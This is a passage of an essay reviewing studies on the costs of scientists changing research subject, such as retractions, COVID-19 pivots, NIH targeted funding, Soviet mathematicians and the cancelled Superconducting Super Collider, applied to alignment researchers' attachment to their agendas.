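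Even the smaller figure may not measure the effect of changing subject. A statistician who spends a week helping a friend with a medical paper is recorded as making a large pivot, even though she put little effort into it. Another scientist might change subject because she has run out of ideas in her old one, and her next paper in the old subject might have done badly too.

Another possibility is that the work is as good as ever but the new audience doesn't know the author. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, where the author's reputation with readers should be roughly constant. The drop shrank from 4.1 to 3.1 points, so something other than reputation would account for about three quarters of it. However, weaker papers often end up in weaker journals, so comparing only papers within a journal may also have removed some of the real difference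 in quality.

Being known in a discipline seems to matter even at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studied applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little expertise or reputation to lose. Those applying in a new discipline were still at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who published in that discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. The letter itself probably accounts for only part of this effect, because applicants who can find such a referee may also be better prepared.

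Specialized skill builds up over a career, but the penalty for pivoting grew only slowly with experience when Hill and colleagues compared researchers with one another. Each year since a researcher's first publication added 1.6% of the penalty's starting size, which would make it about a third larger after twenty years. Within individual careers, the drop for a full-scale pivot went from 5.0 points in the first three years to 3.1 points after ten or more, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the two figures could be the same. Neither comparison clearly suggests that a researcher who has spent two years on an agenda would avoid the penalty.

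### When a paper they relied on is retracted

To get closer to cause and effect, Hill and colleagues used retractions as an outside event that would push scientists away from their subject. When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its backing for the results, and anyone who has built on them has a reason to work on something else. Retractions are the closest parallel in the publication record to a research agenda that turns out to be wrong.

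They began with 13,455 retracted papers and found 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction. They left out the papers' authors, whose careers the retraction might harm directly. Their comparison group was 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had been publishing at a similar rate. As in the studies of displaced workers, the effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the comparison group.

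They repeated the exercise in psychology, where a 2015 project had tried to reproduce 100 findings published in 2008 and failed with 64.

| | Researchers affected | Effect on pivot size | Effect on hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had cited a retracted paper at least once** | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 points |
| **Had cited a retracted paper at least twice** | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 points |
| **Psychologists who had repeatedly cited a failed finding** | 843 | +0.014 | −1.5 points |

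People who had relied on the paper more heavily moved further and lost more, as one would expect if the retraction was the cause. But the average shift of 0.025 was small, about an eighth of the usual step into a new broad field. It could reflect a few people leaving their subject while nearly everyone else carried on, or most people adjusting slightly. Many of the 164,988 people had cited the paper only once, among dozens of others, and had little reason to change anything.

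The fall in hits also seems too large for such a small move to explain. If the retraction did harm only by making people pivot, a drop of 0.4 percentage points for a shift of 0.025 implies a drop of 16 points over the full scale. That is about four times the 4.1 points found within researchers' own papers, and more than most researchers could lose, since the average chance of a hit is 5%. For the psychologists, the same calculation gives a drop of 112 points, which is impossible, although the estimate is very imprecise. Retractions and failed replications probably damage later work in other ways too. They may make it harder to find readers for work in a discredited line, or invalidate results that a researcher who leaves was counting on.

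*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found that the damage fell mainly on the retracted paper's authors and that the topic stayed as popular as before. This gives some reason to doubt that readers desert the subject. But a large topic can stay popular while researchers abandon a small line of work within it, so the finding doesn't settle how much of the 0.4 points came from moving.

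Accidental error caused only about 24% of the retractions in that study, and some of the others involved fabricated or falsified data. An alignment agenda is more likely to disappoint slowly, through a series of results that its supporters and critics interpret differently. The psychology findings fit this pattern better, but they cover only 843 people.

### The rush to COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists towards a new subject without discrediting their old one. About 95,500 papers in 2020 mentioned the disease or the virus that causes it in the title or abstract. These papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by how often its journal had published highly cited papers in the past.

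Across COVID-19 papers as a whole, larger pivots went with less successful journals. When fields were counted separately, this was true in only 59.5% of them, not much more than the 50% expected by chance, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. That count gives a field with 20 papers the same weight as one with thousands, so the lower figure doesn't show that the penalty for pivoting mostly disappears when the new subject is important enough.

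In more than four fifths of fields, scientists who published on COVID-19 had longer careers and more successful earlier work than colleagues who didn't. Their papers had an average of 1.5 more authors than was normal for the field, and an unusually large number of those authors had never worked together before. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with better results, though neither removed the penalty. For an alignment researcher, the equivalent might be to write the first few papers on a new agenda with someone who already works on it.

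The larger the pivot, the less likely a paper was to acknowledge a grant. At every pivot size, COVID-19 papers were less likely than other papers to acknowledge one. Hill and colleagues find this natural, since grants support particular agendas. A scientist who wants to change direction may therefore have to do the early work without funding for it.

### What it costs to move a scientist

A funder can try to draw scientists to a new subject by offering money for it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used such offers to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets biomedical researchers propose their own projects, but it sometimes sets money aside for a specific topic, such as new technology for studying the microbes that live in the human body. Scientists who already work on something similar can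 apply with little adjustment, while those whose work is less related have to decide whether the money is worth the change.

Myers scored the distance by comparing the text of each call with the text of each scientist's publications. Texts that share more terms are scored as more similar, and rare terms count for more than common ones. To illustrate one standard deviation on this scale, he gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a fairly close next project. A DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, a difference most outsiders would hardly notice.

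He then looked at 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, about one in 1,800 of which led to an application. In one version of his estimates, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work raised the chance of an application by 0.175 percentage points, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 0.041 points. The funder would therefore need to add more than four standard deviations of money to make up for one of distance.

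Large prizes also attract more competitors, which could make the estimated effect of money too low. To account for this, Myers predicted how many other scientists would apply, based on how close each was to the topic. With expected competition held constant, the estimated effect of money rose from 0.024 to 0.041 points, but distance from the topic still mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1% of scientists to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

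Myers's published abstract says only that a small change of direction takes "a substantial amount of funding", but the online appendix says that a change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding. The abstract of a 2018 draft, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the same multiple and a figure of $1 million a year. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked "quite similar", but in the published version Myers concludes that targeted calls may more than recover their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

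The averages in the appendix show the same pattern. Applicants to targeted calls and applicants to open competitions had each published about 17 papers as first or last author before the funding decision. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published 10.3 and applicants to open competitions published 9.0. These are raw averages for groups doing somewhat different kinds of research, and they include applicants who received no funding.

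The high price of redirection includes both switching costs in the narrow sense and attachment to the work, and the estimate doesn't separate them. The stake in an agenda combines the two in much the same way. Myers mentions specialized knowledge, preferences about what to work on, and laboratory equipment that often costs more than $100,000 apiece. A scientist who believed her present subject would save more lives would also want a lot of money to leave it. Equipment would be a trivial part of the total for an agent-foundations researcher, who needs little of it.

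NIH staff also told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps where few scientists have chosen to work. Some of the money may have gone to overcoming whatever made those topics unpopular. An alignment funder might pay less if researchers already found the new agenda attractive.

In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers describes comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the funding call, but both differences faded after four to five years. The winners may have gone back to their old subjects once the money ran out. Alternatively, some of the losers, who had also been interested enough to apply, may have moved to the new subject without the grant, which would have closed the gap even if no winners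 went back.

### The first paper and the tenth

A researcher deciding whether to change agendas needs to know how long the penalty lasts. Hill and colleagues' main measure isn't well suited to answering that, because it compares each paper only with its author's work from the previous three years. Someone who moved from theory to interpretability five years ago and has published steadily since would now have a small pivot, so if her latest paper is a hit, it counts as a success for people who stay put. Hill and colleagues still found the penalty when they compared each paper with all of its author's earlier work, but that comparison mixes people's first papers in a new subject with their later ones.

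*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* followed its doctoral applicants for longer than most people in these studies were followed. It found that those who had changed discipline and won a place were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to publish exceptional work. That counts against the hope that an early struggle leads to unusual success later. But these students were beginners with little training in their new field, and an experienced engineer who joins an evaluation team is in a different position.

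Comparing people's tenth papers in a new subject would also be misleading, because it would make the move look safer than it was. Many people whose first few papers failed would have gone back to their old subject or left research before writing a tenth.

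## Studies of age, career stage and willingness to change field

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If this is true of AI alignment, an agenda that has stopped producing results might survive until its founders retire. Researchers have tested the ideas behind Planck's remark by studying whether older scientists are slower to take up new ideas and whether leading scientists hold back their fields while alive.

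### Age and new ideas

Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested the claim about older scientists in 1978, using the acceptance of Darwin's theory of evolution. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, cite this test and two later ones as giving little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. They suggest that revolutions are too important for anyone to ignore for long. Age could matter more for ordinary advances, which are easier to ignore.

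In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya found a difference between career stages in ordinary research, using the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. According to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015), their program picked out common phrases of one to three words from titles and abstracts and looked up when each first appeared. One was "polymerase chain reaction", a technique for copying DNA, which appears in more than 176,000 titles or abstracts, according to BioEd Online. Packalen and Bhattacharya then checked which authors used such phrases early, counting each author's career from their first publication.

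One study found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, although BioEd Online mentions an exception for the very newest scientists. The EDU Ledger's *Less established researchers more prone to try out new ideas* quotes the study's conclusion that "perhaps Charles Darwin and Max Planck were right".

However, adopting a new idea early is a much smaller step than changing field, since a biologist can start using a new way of copying DNA and go on studying the same disease. The teams most likely to try new ideas also had a young first author and an experienced last author. In the life sciences, the first author is usually the junior researcher who did the work, and the last author runs the laboratory. At least some older scientists were therefore helping their teams try new ideas, even if someone else did the learning.

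### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues tested the claim that leading scientists hold back their fields. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper these scientists had published as laboratory heads in their last five years, an algorithm found other papers on similar topics, which gave 3,076 narrow subfields. The researchers compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

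After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. These outsiders published about 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1%, but no more of the least-cited papers.

Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They weren't necessarily young, so the change wasn't simply one generation replacing another. They worked on the subfield's main questions, but used newer ideas from elsewhere and seldom overturned what the dead scientist had established. Their total output stayed about the same because they wrote less in their old subfields. This suggests that some scientists can change subject without publishing less, though those who chose to move may have been the ones who could do so most easily.

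Few of the 452 dead scientists had directly controlled money or journals. Only three had recently served on a panel that judged NIH grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had instead hesitated to challenge a famous person. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% in subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited scientists, and by 4% where the scientist had been less cited.

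These results support only part of Planck's remark. They show how a leading scientist affects other people's choices, but not whether the scientist had resisted new ideas. Most of the effect also came from scientists who died relatively young. It was small for the oldest scientists, whose deaths should have had the largest effect if stubbornness in old age had been the main obstacle.

### American mathematicians and the Soviet arrivals

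The closest evidence on people with highly specialized mathematical skills comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, left after 1992, and around a third of them settled in the United States. After decades of limited contact, Soviet and Western mathematicians had different specialities. Differential equations accounted for almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5% of American ones. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used the arrivals to study which American mathematicians changed field when their own became crowded.

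Borjas and Doran followed 34,318 American mathematicians who had begun publishing before 1992, and compared those whose first paper was in one of the ten most popular fields in Soviet mathematics with those who had started in other fields. In the 1980s, the first group wrote 30% to 35% of their later papers outside the ten fields. By 2005 the figure was about 50%. Those who had started in other fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to move into the ten crowded fields. After allowing for experience and individual differences, Borjas and Doran estimated the increase in moves out of the crowded fields at about 12 percentage points.

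Experienced mathematicians moved out of the crowded fields somewhat less. Borjas and Doran's estimates imply that, among mathematicians from those fields who published one paper a year, the chance of a paper being their first outside the fields rose by about 15 percentage points for those with less than ten years' experience and by 12 points for everyone else. But experience made no reliable difference to how often they wrote outside their original fields when later papers were counted as well as the first.

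Past output better predicted who stayed. Each additional paper a year before 1992 reduced the rise in first moves by about 6 points, so the most productive 1%, who wrote at least 3.5 papers a year, stayed in the fields that the newcomers had joined.

Before 1992, mathematicians who had started in the crowded fields had an average gap of 2.3 years before their first paper in another field. Afterwards, the average was 5.1 years. Those who kept working in the crowded fields took about nine months between papers. Some of the movers may already have been struggling to publish, so the long gap may have been partly a reason for moving rather than a result of it. Borjas and Doran accept that their data can't separate the two explanations.

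The gap widened less for the most productive mathematicians, so changing fields would probably have set them back less than it did their colleagues. Borjas and Doran conclude that these mathematicians stayed because they gained the most from having the Soviet mathematicians nearby, so their staying was not a sign that they were trapped.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that output fell among Americans whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets. More of them moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. Those who stopped publishing disappear from the publication record, so a comparison between people who changed field and people who stayed leaves out some of those who lost the most.

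New mathematicians avoided the crowded fields more than established ones left them. The share of first papers in those fields fell from 32.0% before 1992 to 25.1% afterwards, while the share of all papers by established mathematicians fell only from 33.4% to 31.6%. This resembles the generational change that Planck described, but the reason to leave was increased competition, and nobody had shown that work on differential equations was mistaken. A researcher whose agenda had produced disappointing results would have to reconsider whether the work was sound as well as whether to stay in the field.

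### Three reasons to stay

An older researcher may stay in her field because she has less time to make up the research she would lose by moving. Suppose that changing agenda loses her 3 units of research, then lets her produce 0.2 more units each year. She makes up the loss after 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 years. She may also stay because she is so productive in her current field that she would gain very little by moving, or because she is attached to the effort she has already put in. The table shows a different researcher for each reason, and a newcomer for comparison.

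| | Working years left | Gain per year from moving | Total gain after the cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer** | 30 | 0.2 | 3 | Moves |
| **Researcher near retirement** | 10 | 0.2 | −1 | Stays |
| **Expert in the old field** | 30 | 0.05 | −1.5 | Stays |
| **Researcher attached to past effort** | 30 | 0.2 | 3 | Stays |

A researcher may stay with an agenda because she enjoys the work, believes in the agenda, or is attached to the effort she has already put in. Only the last of these is an error of reasoning, because past effort is a sunk cost.

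Some reluctance to move may also be good for science as a whole. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, describes a model by Acemoglu in which scientists put too little effort into subjects that might become valuable later, because someone else may collect the reward. Scientists stuck in unfashionable subjects partly correct this. If everyone could switch freely to the most promising alignment agenda of the year, few people might still understand the others.

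### What would tell the reasons apart

Researchers who have spent longer in a field usually have less of their career left, but not always, so a study could separate the effects of the two. It could compare 60-year-olds and 35-year-olds who all have ten years' experience. It could also look at what happens when a university raises its retirement age. This doesn't change the staff's skills or past work, so if they become more willing to change field soon afterwards, the short time they had left to benefit from a move was deterring them.

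Lost productivity should discourage a move most when the new work makes little use of a researcher's existing skills. If an experienced interpretability engineer is willing to join an evaluation team but refuses to take up theorem proving, the expected drop in her output is a likely explanation. She might just dislike proofs, though, so it would help to know how productive similar engineers are after such a move.

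To test for attachment to past effort, researchers need to compare people who have equal skills and prospects but paid different amounts for their training. A training programme could waive a modest fee for half its students, chosen by lottery. If the students who paid were more reluctant to leave the field several years later, their past spending would be the likely reason, because everyone had received the same training.

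None of the studies above makes these comparisons. Packalen and Bhattacharya measured years since first publication, which reflect both experience and time left to work. *The Age of Invention*, Bencks's study of more than 3.6 million US patents, gives some support to the productivity explanation. It reports that older inventors relied more on knowledge and experience and built on past inventions, while younger ones relied more on abstract reasoning. But older inventors could also have stayed with what they knew out of habit.

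Borjas and Doran's results give some reason to doubt that experienced mathematicians stayed because they were slow to retrain. Once past output was taken into account, experience had no reliable effect on how much longer a first paper in a new field took. Hill and colleagues' study of pivots likewise found no clear growth in the penalty within individual careers. Other possible reasons for staying are having fewer years left to benefit from a move, attachment to past effort, and job security. A tenured mathematician can stay in a crowded field that a younger colleague has to leave to find a job.

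### Young researchers and founders

Alignment research is a young field, so many of its researchers are probably early in their careers. They have had less time to build skills specific to one agenda, and they have more years left to make up for what they lose by changing. The field may therefore be able to change direction more easily than the studies of established scientists suggest.

But a researcher may have to make up for the loss from changing field well before she retires. If a 28-year-old expects AI systems to take over most alignment research within five years, a change that takes fifteen years to make up for the loss is no use to her. She would need to gain more than 0.6 units a year, instead of 0.2, to make up for it in time. Young researchers also tend to have less secure jobs. A tenured mathematician might survive five years without a paper, but someone living on one-year grants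 probably wouldn't.

The founders of an agenda may be more tied to it than their age suggests, because they have usually spent longer on it than anyone else and much of their reputation depends on it. They may also make it harder for other people to change its direction. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders' output in a subfield rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist who had written a large share of its papers, compared with 7% when the share was smaller. The founder of an alignment agenda may have written most of the work on it.

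A founder's closest colleagues may have nearly as much to lose as the founder. Azoulay and colleagues found tentative signs that, after a scientist died, outsiders were slower to enter the subfield if the scientist's collaborators held influential positions or received much of its funding. An agenda could therefore continue in the same direction after its founder leaves or changes their mind.

Founders may still be among the people best able to start again, as the most productive mathematicians were. Their influence also isn't necessarily harmful. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that keeping outsiders at a distance can help a new field, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's results. A new alignment agenda may need several years of this protection before anyone can judge it fairly, and by then its founder will have more to lose from a negative verdict.

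## Where physicists went after the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled

In October 1993 the US Congress stopped funding the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Unlike most of the scientists who faced Soviet competition or a retraction, the physicists who had come to build it could not stay in their old subject.

The Superconducting Super Collider was to occupy a ring-shaped tunnel 87 kilometres long around the town of Waxahachie, south of Dallas. Magnets would steer two beams of protons round the ring in opposite directions and make them collide. The design energy was 40 trillion electron volts (Riordan, 2016, *A bridge too far*), nearly three times that of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built later. American physicists wanted that much energy so they could be sure of finding the Higgs boson, or whatever else gives particles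 their mass.

President Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By the autumn of 1993 the estimate was at least $11 billion, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013). The House of Representatives rejected further funding on 19 October, though sources differ on the vote count (282 to 143 in The Scientist, 264 to 159 in Blyth 2013). Congress ended the project two days later, after the federal government and Texas had together spent about $2 billion. Few opponents had called the physics unsound. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the House opposition, as calling the collider good science that wasn't affordable.

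### Closing the laboratory

According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), nearly 2,000 of the collider laboratory's staff of about 2,100 received termination notices between Thanksgiving and Christmas. John Peoples ran the shutdown while also directing Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. He said he would hire 18 of the collider's 150 high-energy physicists for Fermilab, although 120 people there were about to retire or leave.

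Congress set aside $640 million for the shutdown. A committee advising Texas recommended spending $20 million to $30 million a year to keep perhaps 100 scientists and engineers on the site, because the magnets and computers would be little use without people who understood them. Some of the best staff were already leaving, and the committee thought Texas had only a few months to act. The specialists' knowledge was probably also most useful alongside the equipment, so both became less useful when nobody offered to pay for reusing the site.

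In late May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to spend any more money. The last of the laboratory's 190 physicists with doctorates left for a new job in mid-June, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995).

### How many left physics

The journal Science estimated on 28 October 1994 that about half of the physicists had found work outside the field, and this is the figure usually cited. Physics Today repeated it in 1995 without explaining how Science had arrived at it. Scientific American describes it as a survey, but doesn't say how many people were surveyed or replied. The magazine was still using the figure in 2013, which suggests that nobody had published a better one.

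The estimate was also made too early to cover everyone. Suppose that 150 of the 190 had left the laboratory by then, and that half of those, 75 people, were working outside physics. The final share who left physics would be 39% if the other 40 all stayed in the field, or 61% if they all left it. Some of the 75 might also have returned to physics.

Many people who worked on the collider aren't among the 190 because a university or another national laboratory paid them. Fred Gilman, who ran the research division, said it had grown to almost 300 people by 1993, counting visitors (Zierler, 2020, *Fred Gilman*). People with another employer were more likely to have a job to go back to. *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* (Hsu, February 1994) reported that most Harvard professors on the project could return to other work, although Harvard had to lay off two engineers.

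According to Riordan, many of the collider's original advocates went back to tenured posts after 1988, while many younger physicists without tenure moved to Texas. The figure of one half therefore describes a laboratory staff that was unusually vulnerable to a cancellation.

It also has no comparison group. If 30% of similar physicists would have left the field in those years anyway, the cancellation would account for only 20 of the 50 percentage points. The academic job market was weak. Two of Blyth's Harvard roommates, both doctoral students in theoretical physics, saw it collapsing and joined an investment bank in New York. But the cancellation probably made that market worse for every physicist, in which case comparing the laboratory's staff with physicists elsewhere would understate the damage.

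### Which skills other employers wanted

Jim Dunlea had worked on GEM, one of the collider's planned detectors. After the cancellation he saw little future in high-energy physics, and he told Physics Today that one problem was "getting people to understand what you did and what skills you had". He eventually found work with I-Kinetics, a consultancy that helped companies use new information systems, which placed him at Fidelity Investments starting in February 1994. The president of I-Kinetics had been a physicist, so he could probably judge Dunlea's experience better than most employers.

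John McGill, an accelerator physicist, spent his last year at the laboratory overseeing its computing department and shutting down its machines. Some employers called him because he had acquired a general skill alongside his speciality. He had learned about client-server systems, in which desktop computers draw on a shared central one.

By the summer of 1995, George Yost had apparently not found a permanent job in physics, despite his experience as a leader of the GEM detector project. He still hoped for one, but he had taught himself the programming language Visual Basic and planned to live on contract work if he could get any.

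Gilman did much better. He had given up tenure at Stanford for the collider, knowing it might be cancelled, and in July 1995 he took a named chair in theoretical physics at Carnegie Mellon University. A physics department could judge him on more than two decades of theoretical research, whatever it thought of his work in Texas.

These four cases can't show how common each outcome was. In a letter to the New York Times quoted by KUNC (2011), researchers claimed that many of the collider's physicists found jobs on Wall Street, but they gave no number. They were warning against the closure of another collider, Fermilab's Tevatron, so the story suited their argument.

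Physicists disagreed about how well their training carried over to other work. Anthony Mann, a physics professor at Tufts University, told Hsu that it carried over to Wall Street "amazingly readily". Malcolm Duncan, a theorist at the University of Iowa who wasn't on the collider's staff, went to law school partly because he thought industry wouldn't value his skills, according to AdjunctNation's *Malcolm Duncan and the New Laws of Physics* (2001). Both could be partly right if physicists had useful skills that few employers recognized. Duncan may also have underestimated his prospects in industry, but he had to decide based on what he believed at the time.

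Some losses had little to do with skill. Cas Milner, who had worked on the collider for four years, went to Wall Street when academic posts were slow to appear. He told the Dallas Observer that he had lost all the equity in his Dallas house (*How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*). Two dozen Russian physicists at the laboratory had much worse prospects than most of their American colleagues, because Russia had little money for science. One of them, Oleg Prokofiev, said that bread and milk now mattered more there than science (*Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1993).

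### Physicists who kept building detectors

Some physicists kept their research line and changed organization, as Abram Demski did after MIRI closed its agent-foundations team. Others found different combinations.

| | Kept working on colliders | Left collider research |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept their employer** | Ryszard Stroynowski stayed at Southern Methodist University and worked on an LHC detector | Mann stayed at Tufts and planned to study neutrinos |
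| **Changed employer** | Peoples planned to hire 18 physicists for Fermilab | Dunlea went to I-Kinetics |

Stroynowski had moved to Dallas in 1991 to design a giant magnet for the Texas collider. The Dallas Observer reported that after the cancellation he couldn't bring himself to leave the researchers and students he had attracted to the university. His group later designed part of ATLAS, one of the LHC's detectors, and he managed the design and construction of a major component that tracks the particles from collisions. Kaushik De also stayed in the area, working at the University of Texas at Arlington, and later developed a system that let physicists use computers around the world to analyse LHC data. He continued in the same line of research, though much of his work was now computing.

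These physicists could keep using their knowledge of detectors, while Dunlea had to find an employer who would pay for his more general skills. None of the accounts compares the two groups' later pay or output, so it isn't clear which group lost more. Those who stayed also had to wait for the LHC, which circulated its first beams in 2008. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, nearly nineteen years after the vote in Congress.

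CERN also had limited room for Americans. In early 1994 its member countries hadn't yet approved the LHC. George Brandenburg, who directed Harvard's high-energy physics laboratory, told Hsu that the Europeans had already gone a long way towards deciding who would do what. His colleague Gary Feldman expected them to ask the United States for $400 million. Physicists with the same speciality were therefore looking for work at the same time, and few places could use their skills. Lazear's model leaves out this situation, in which similar employers stop hiring just as a specialist needs them.

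Mann could have tried to join the LHC but didn't want to travel constantly to Europe. He accepted that neutrino research offered less chance of a breakthrough, and he also risked the penalty that Hill and colleagues found for work far from an author's earlier subjects. He left collider research because of where he wanted to live and work, so his publication record alone could mislead readers about why he changed subject.

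McGill wondered whether many physicists had overreacted at first by seeing "nothing but darkness and death for the field". Particle physics in the United States survived. Between 1993 and 2013, the American Physical Society's division for accelerator physicists shrank by 361 members, from 3.4% to 2.3% of the society's membership, according to Scientific American. People who left in the first few months may have underestimated their chances of staying, though they couldn't have known that the LHC would succeed.

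### Fear for careers before the vote

While Congress was deciding the collider's fate, many physicists argued that particle physics might lose its vitality, or even its future, without the machine (Hoke, *Erosion Of Congressional Support For Supercollider Frustrates, Angers Nation's High-Energy Physicists*). A physicist could make that argument out of worry about her own job or out of concern only for the physics.

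Some of the best-known defenders of the collider had little personally at risk. Steven Weinberg, who visited dozens of legislators, had a Nobel Prize and a professorship at the University of Texas. In a passage quoted by Jacobs (2012), he wrote that particle physicists are really motivated by a sense that simple universal principles govern the world. He once asked a congressman on the radio whether learning the laws of nature deserved a high priority, and the congressman said it did not.

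Other supporters spoke of jobs and useful spin-offs, according to Time. Philip Anderson, a physicist from another branch of physics who testified against the collider, recalled that misleading claims about spin-offs incensed him and other critics (Thomas, 2025, *The Superconducting Super Collider*). Supporters may have exaggerated because they feared for their careers. They may also have sincerely believed in the collider's scientific value but needed other arguments, since the congressman's answer suggests that an appeal to the laws of nature wouldn't win many votes. The critics had their own interests too, because many physicists in other branches feared that the collider would take their funding.

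The 1990 decision to keep the machine at full size is better evidence of belief. Wolfgang Panofsky, a former director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory SLAC, wanted to reduce the energy from 40 to 35 trillion electron volts to save hundreds of millions of dollars. A panel led by Sidney Drell, SLAC's deputy director, unanimously endorsed the full 40. Gilman recalled that physicists were already asking what would happen to SLAC's budget once the collider was running, so Drell was supporting a machine that might compete with his own laboratory for money. Politics mattered too, because a smaller collider would have made it harder to explain why the United States shouldn't join the LHC instead.

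People close to Senator Bennett Johnston, the collider's leading supporter in Congress, said he was disappointed that many high-energy physicists had stayed out of the political fight. Their absence suggests that fear for careers was not widespread, although each physicist may have thought that one more letter would make no difference. The best comparison would be between the laboratory's untenured staff and tenured professors working on the same detectors. Both groups knew the physics, but the staff had more to lose, so stronger private support for the collider among them would have suggested self-interest.

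Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider over its cost, while the scientific case for it was still intact, so the staff never had to decide whether their own research had failed. American particle physicists had come closer to such a decision ten years earlier, over Isabelle, a collider under construction at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Its magnets weren't working properly, and many physicists thought it would be too weak and too late. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told members of the field's advisory panel that he would support a far larger machine if they recommended cancelling Isabelle. The panel agreed unanimously, though with some despondency.

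Giving up the troubled machine at Brookhaven was easier than admitting that a whole research agenda had failed. In return, the field got the promise of a better machine that would need many of the same skills, and the panel represented all of particle physics, not just the staff at Brookhaven. Researchers on a disappointing alignment agenda might also find it easier to stop if a funder offered them new work that used most of what they already knew.

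## Pay comparisons and what researchers give up for a mission

Part of a researcher's stake in an agenda is attachment to the work, which wage records don't show directly. Economists try to measure this attachment by how much pay people give up for it. A compensating wage difference is the pay a worker gives up for a feature of the job they value, or the extra pay they receive for one they dislike. If a researcher turns down $200,000 from a bank to earn $170,000 at an alignment nonprofit, and the jobs are otherwise alike, she values the work at no less than $30,000 a year. But salary data usually omit the offer she turned down.

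### Why comparing people misleads

Suppose that letting scientists publish costs a company money, so the companies that allow it hire only very able people. An able biologist gets two offers, $200,000 from a firm that keeps its research secret and $170,000 from one that lets her publish, and she takes the lower one. A less able biologist gets one offer, $120,000 from a secretive firm. A salary survey would show the biologist who publishes earning $50,000 more than the other, even though she gave up $30,000 to publish. Because able people often get both better pay and better work, comparing salaries between people can hide how much pay they gave up for the work.

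Pay comparisons can also overstate what people give up for a mission. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports that studies comparing pay at nonprofits and for-profit companies have had mixed results. One reason may be that less productive workers choose nonprofits, in which case low pay there wouldn't show that anyone had made a sacrifice.

Advertised salaries for alignment researchers have the same problem. The top of Anthropic's advertised range for its interpretability post, $560,000, is 78% above the bottom. If a nonprofit offered 20% less for similar work, that gap would be much smaller than the range for this one job.

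### Several offers to the same scientist

Young scientists often receive several job offers before they accept one. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the offers made to each biologist, so differences in ability between biologists didn't affect the comparison.

According to Williams's (2015) MIT lecture notes, *Scientific workforce*, Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre. Sixty-six of them had more than one job offer, for a total of 164 offers. For each offer, he recorded the starting salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the scientist could continue her fellowship projects.

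When Stern compared offers across people, jobs more open to science paid slightly more, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among offers to the same person, however, those jobs paid about 20% less. The pattern held when he left out university posts.

A short model explains what the 20% measures. In the version that Myers teaches, the wage is

w = γ + γ(φβ − α)S,

where γ is what the scientist could earn in a job without science and S is 1 if the job includes science and 0 if it doesn't. Her taste for science, α, lowers her pay. Science may also make her more productive by a fraction β, and she bargains for a share φ of that gain.

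If the able biologist has γ = $200,000, and α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and φ is 0.5, her wage in the job with science is 200,000 × (1 + 0.05 − 0.2) = $170,000. She values science at $40,000 a year, but her pay is only $30,000 lower because the employer shares some of the benefit with her. A pay gap can therefore understate how much someone cares about the work.

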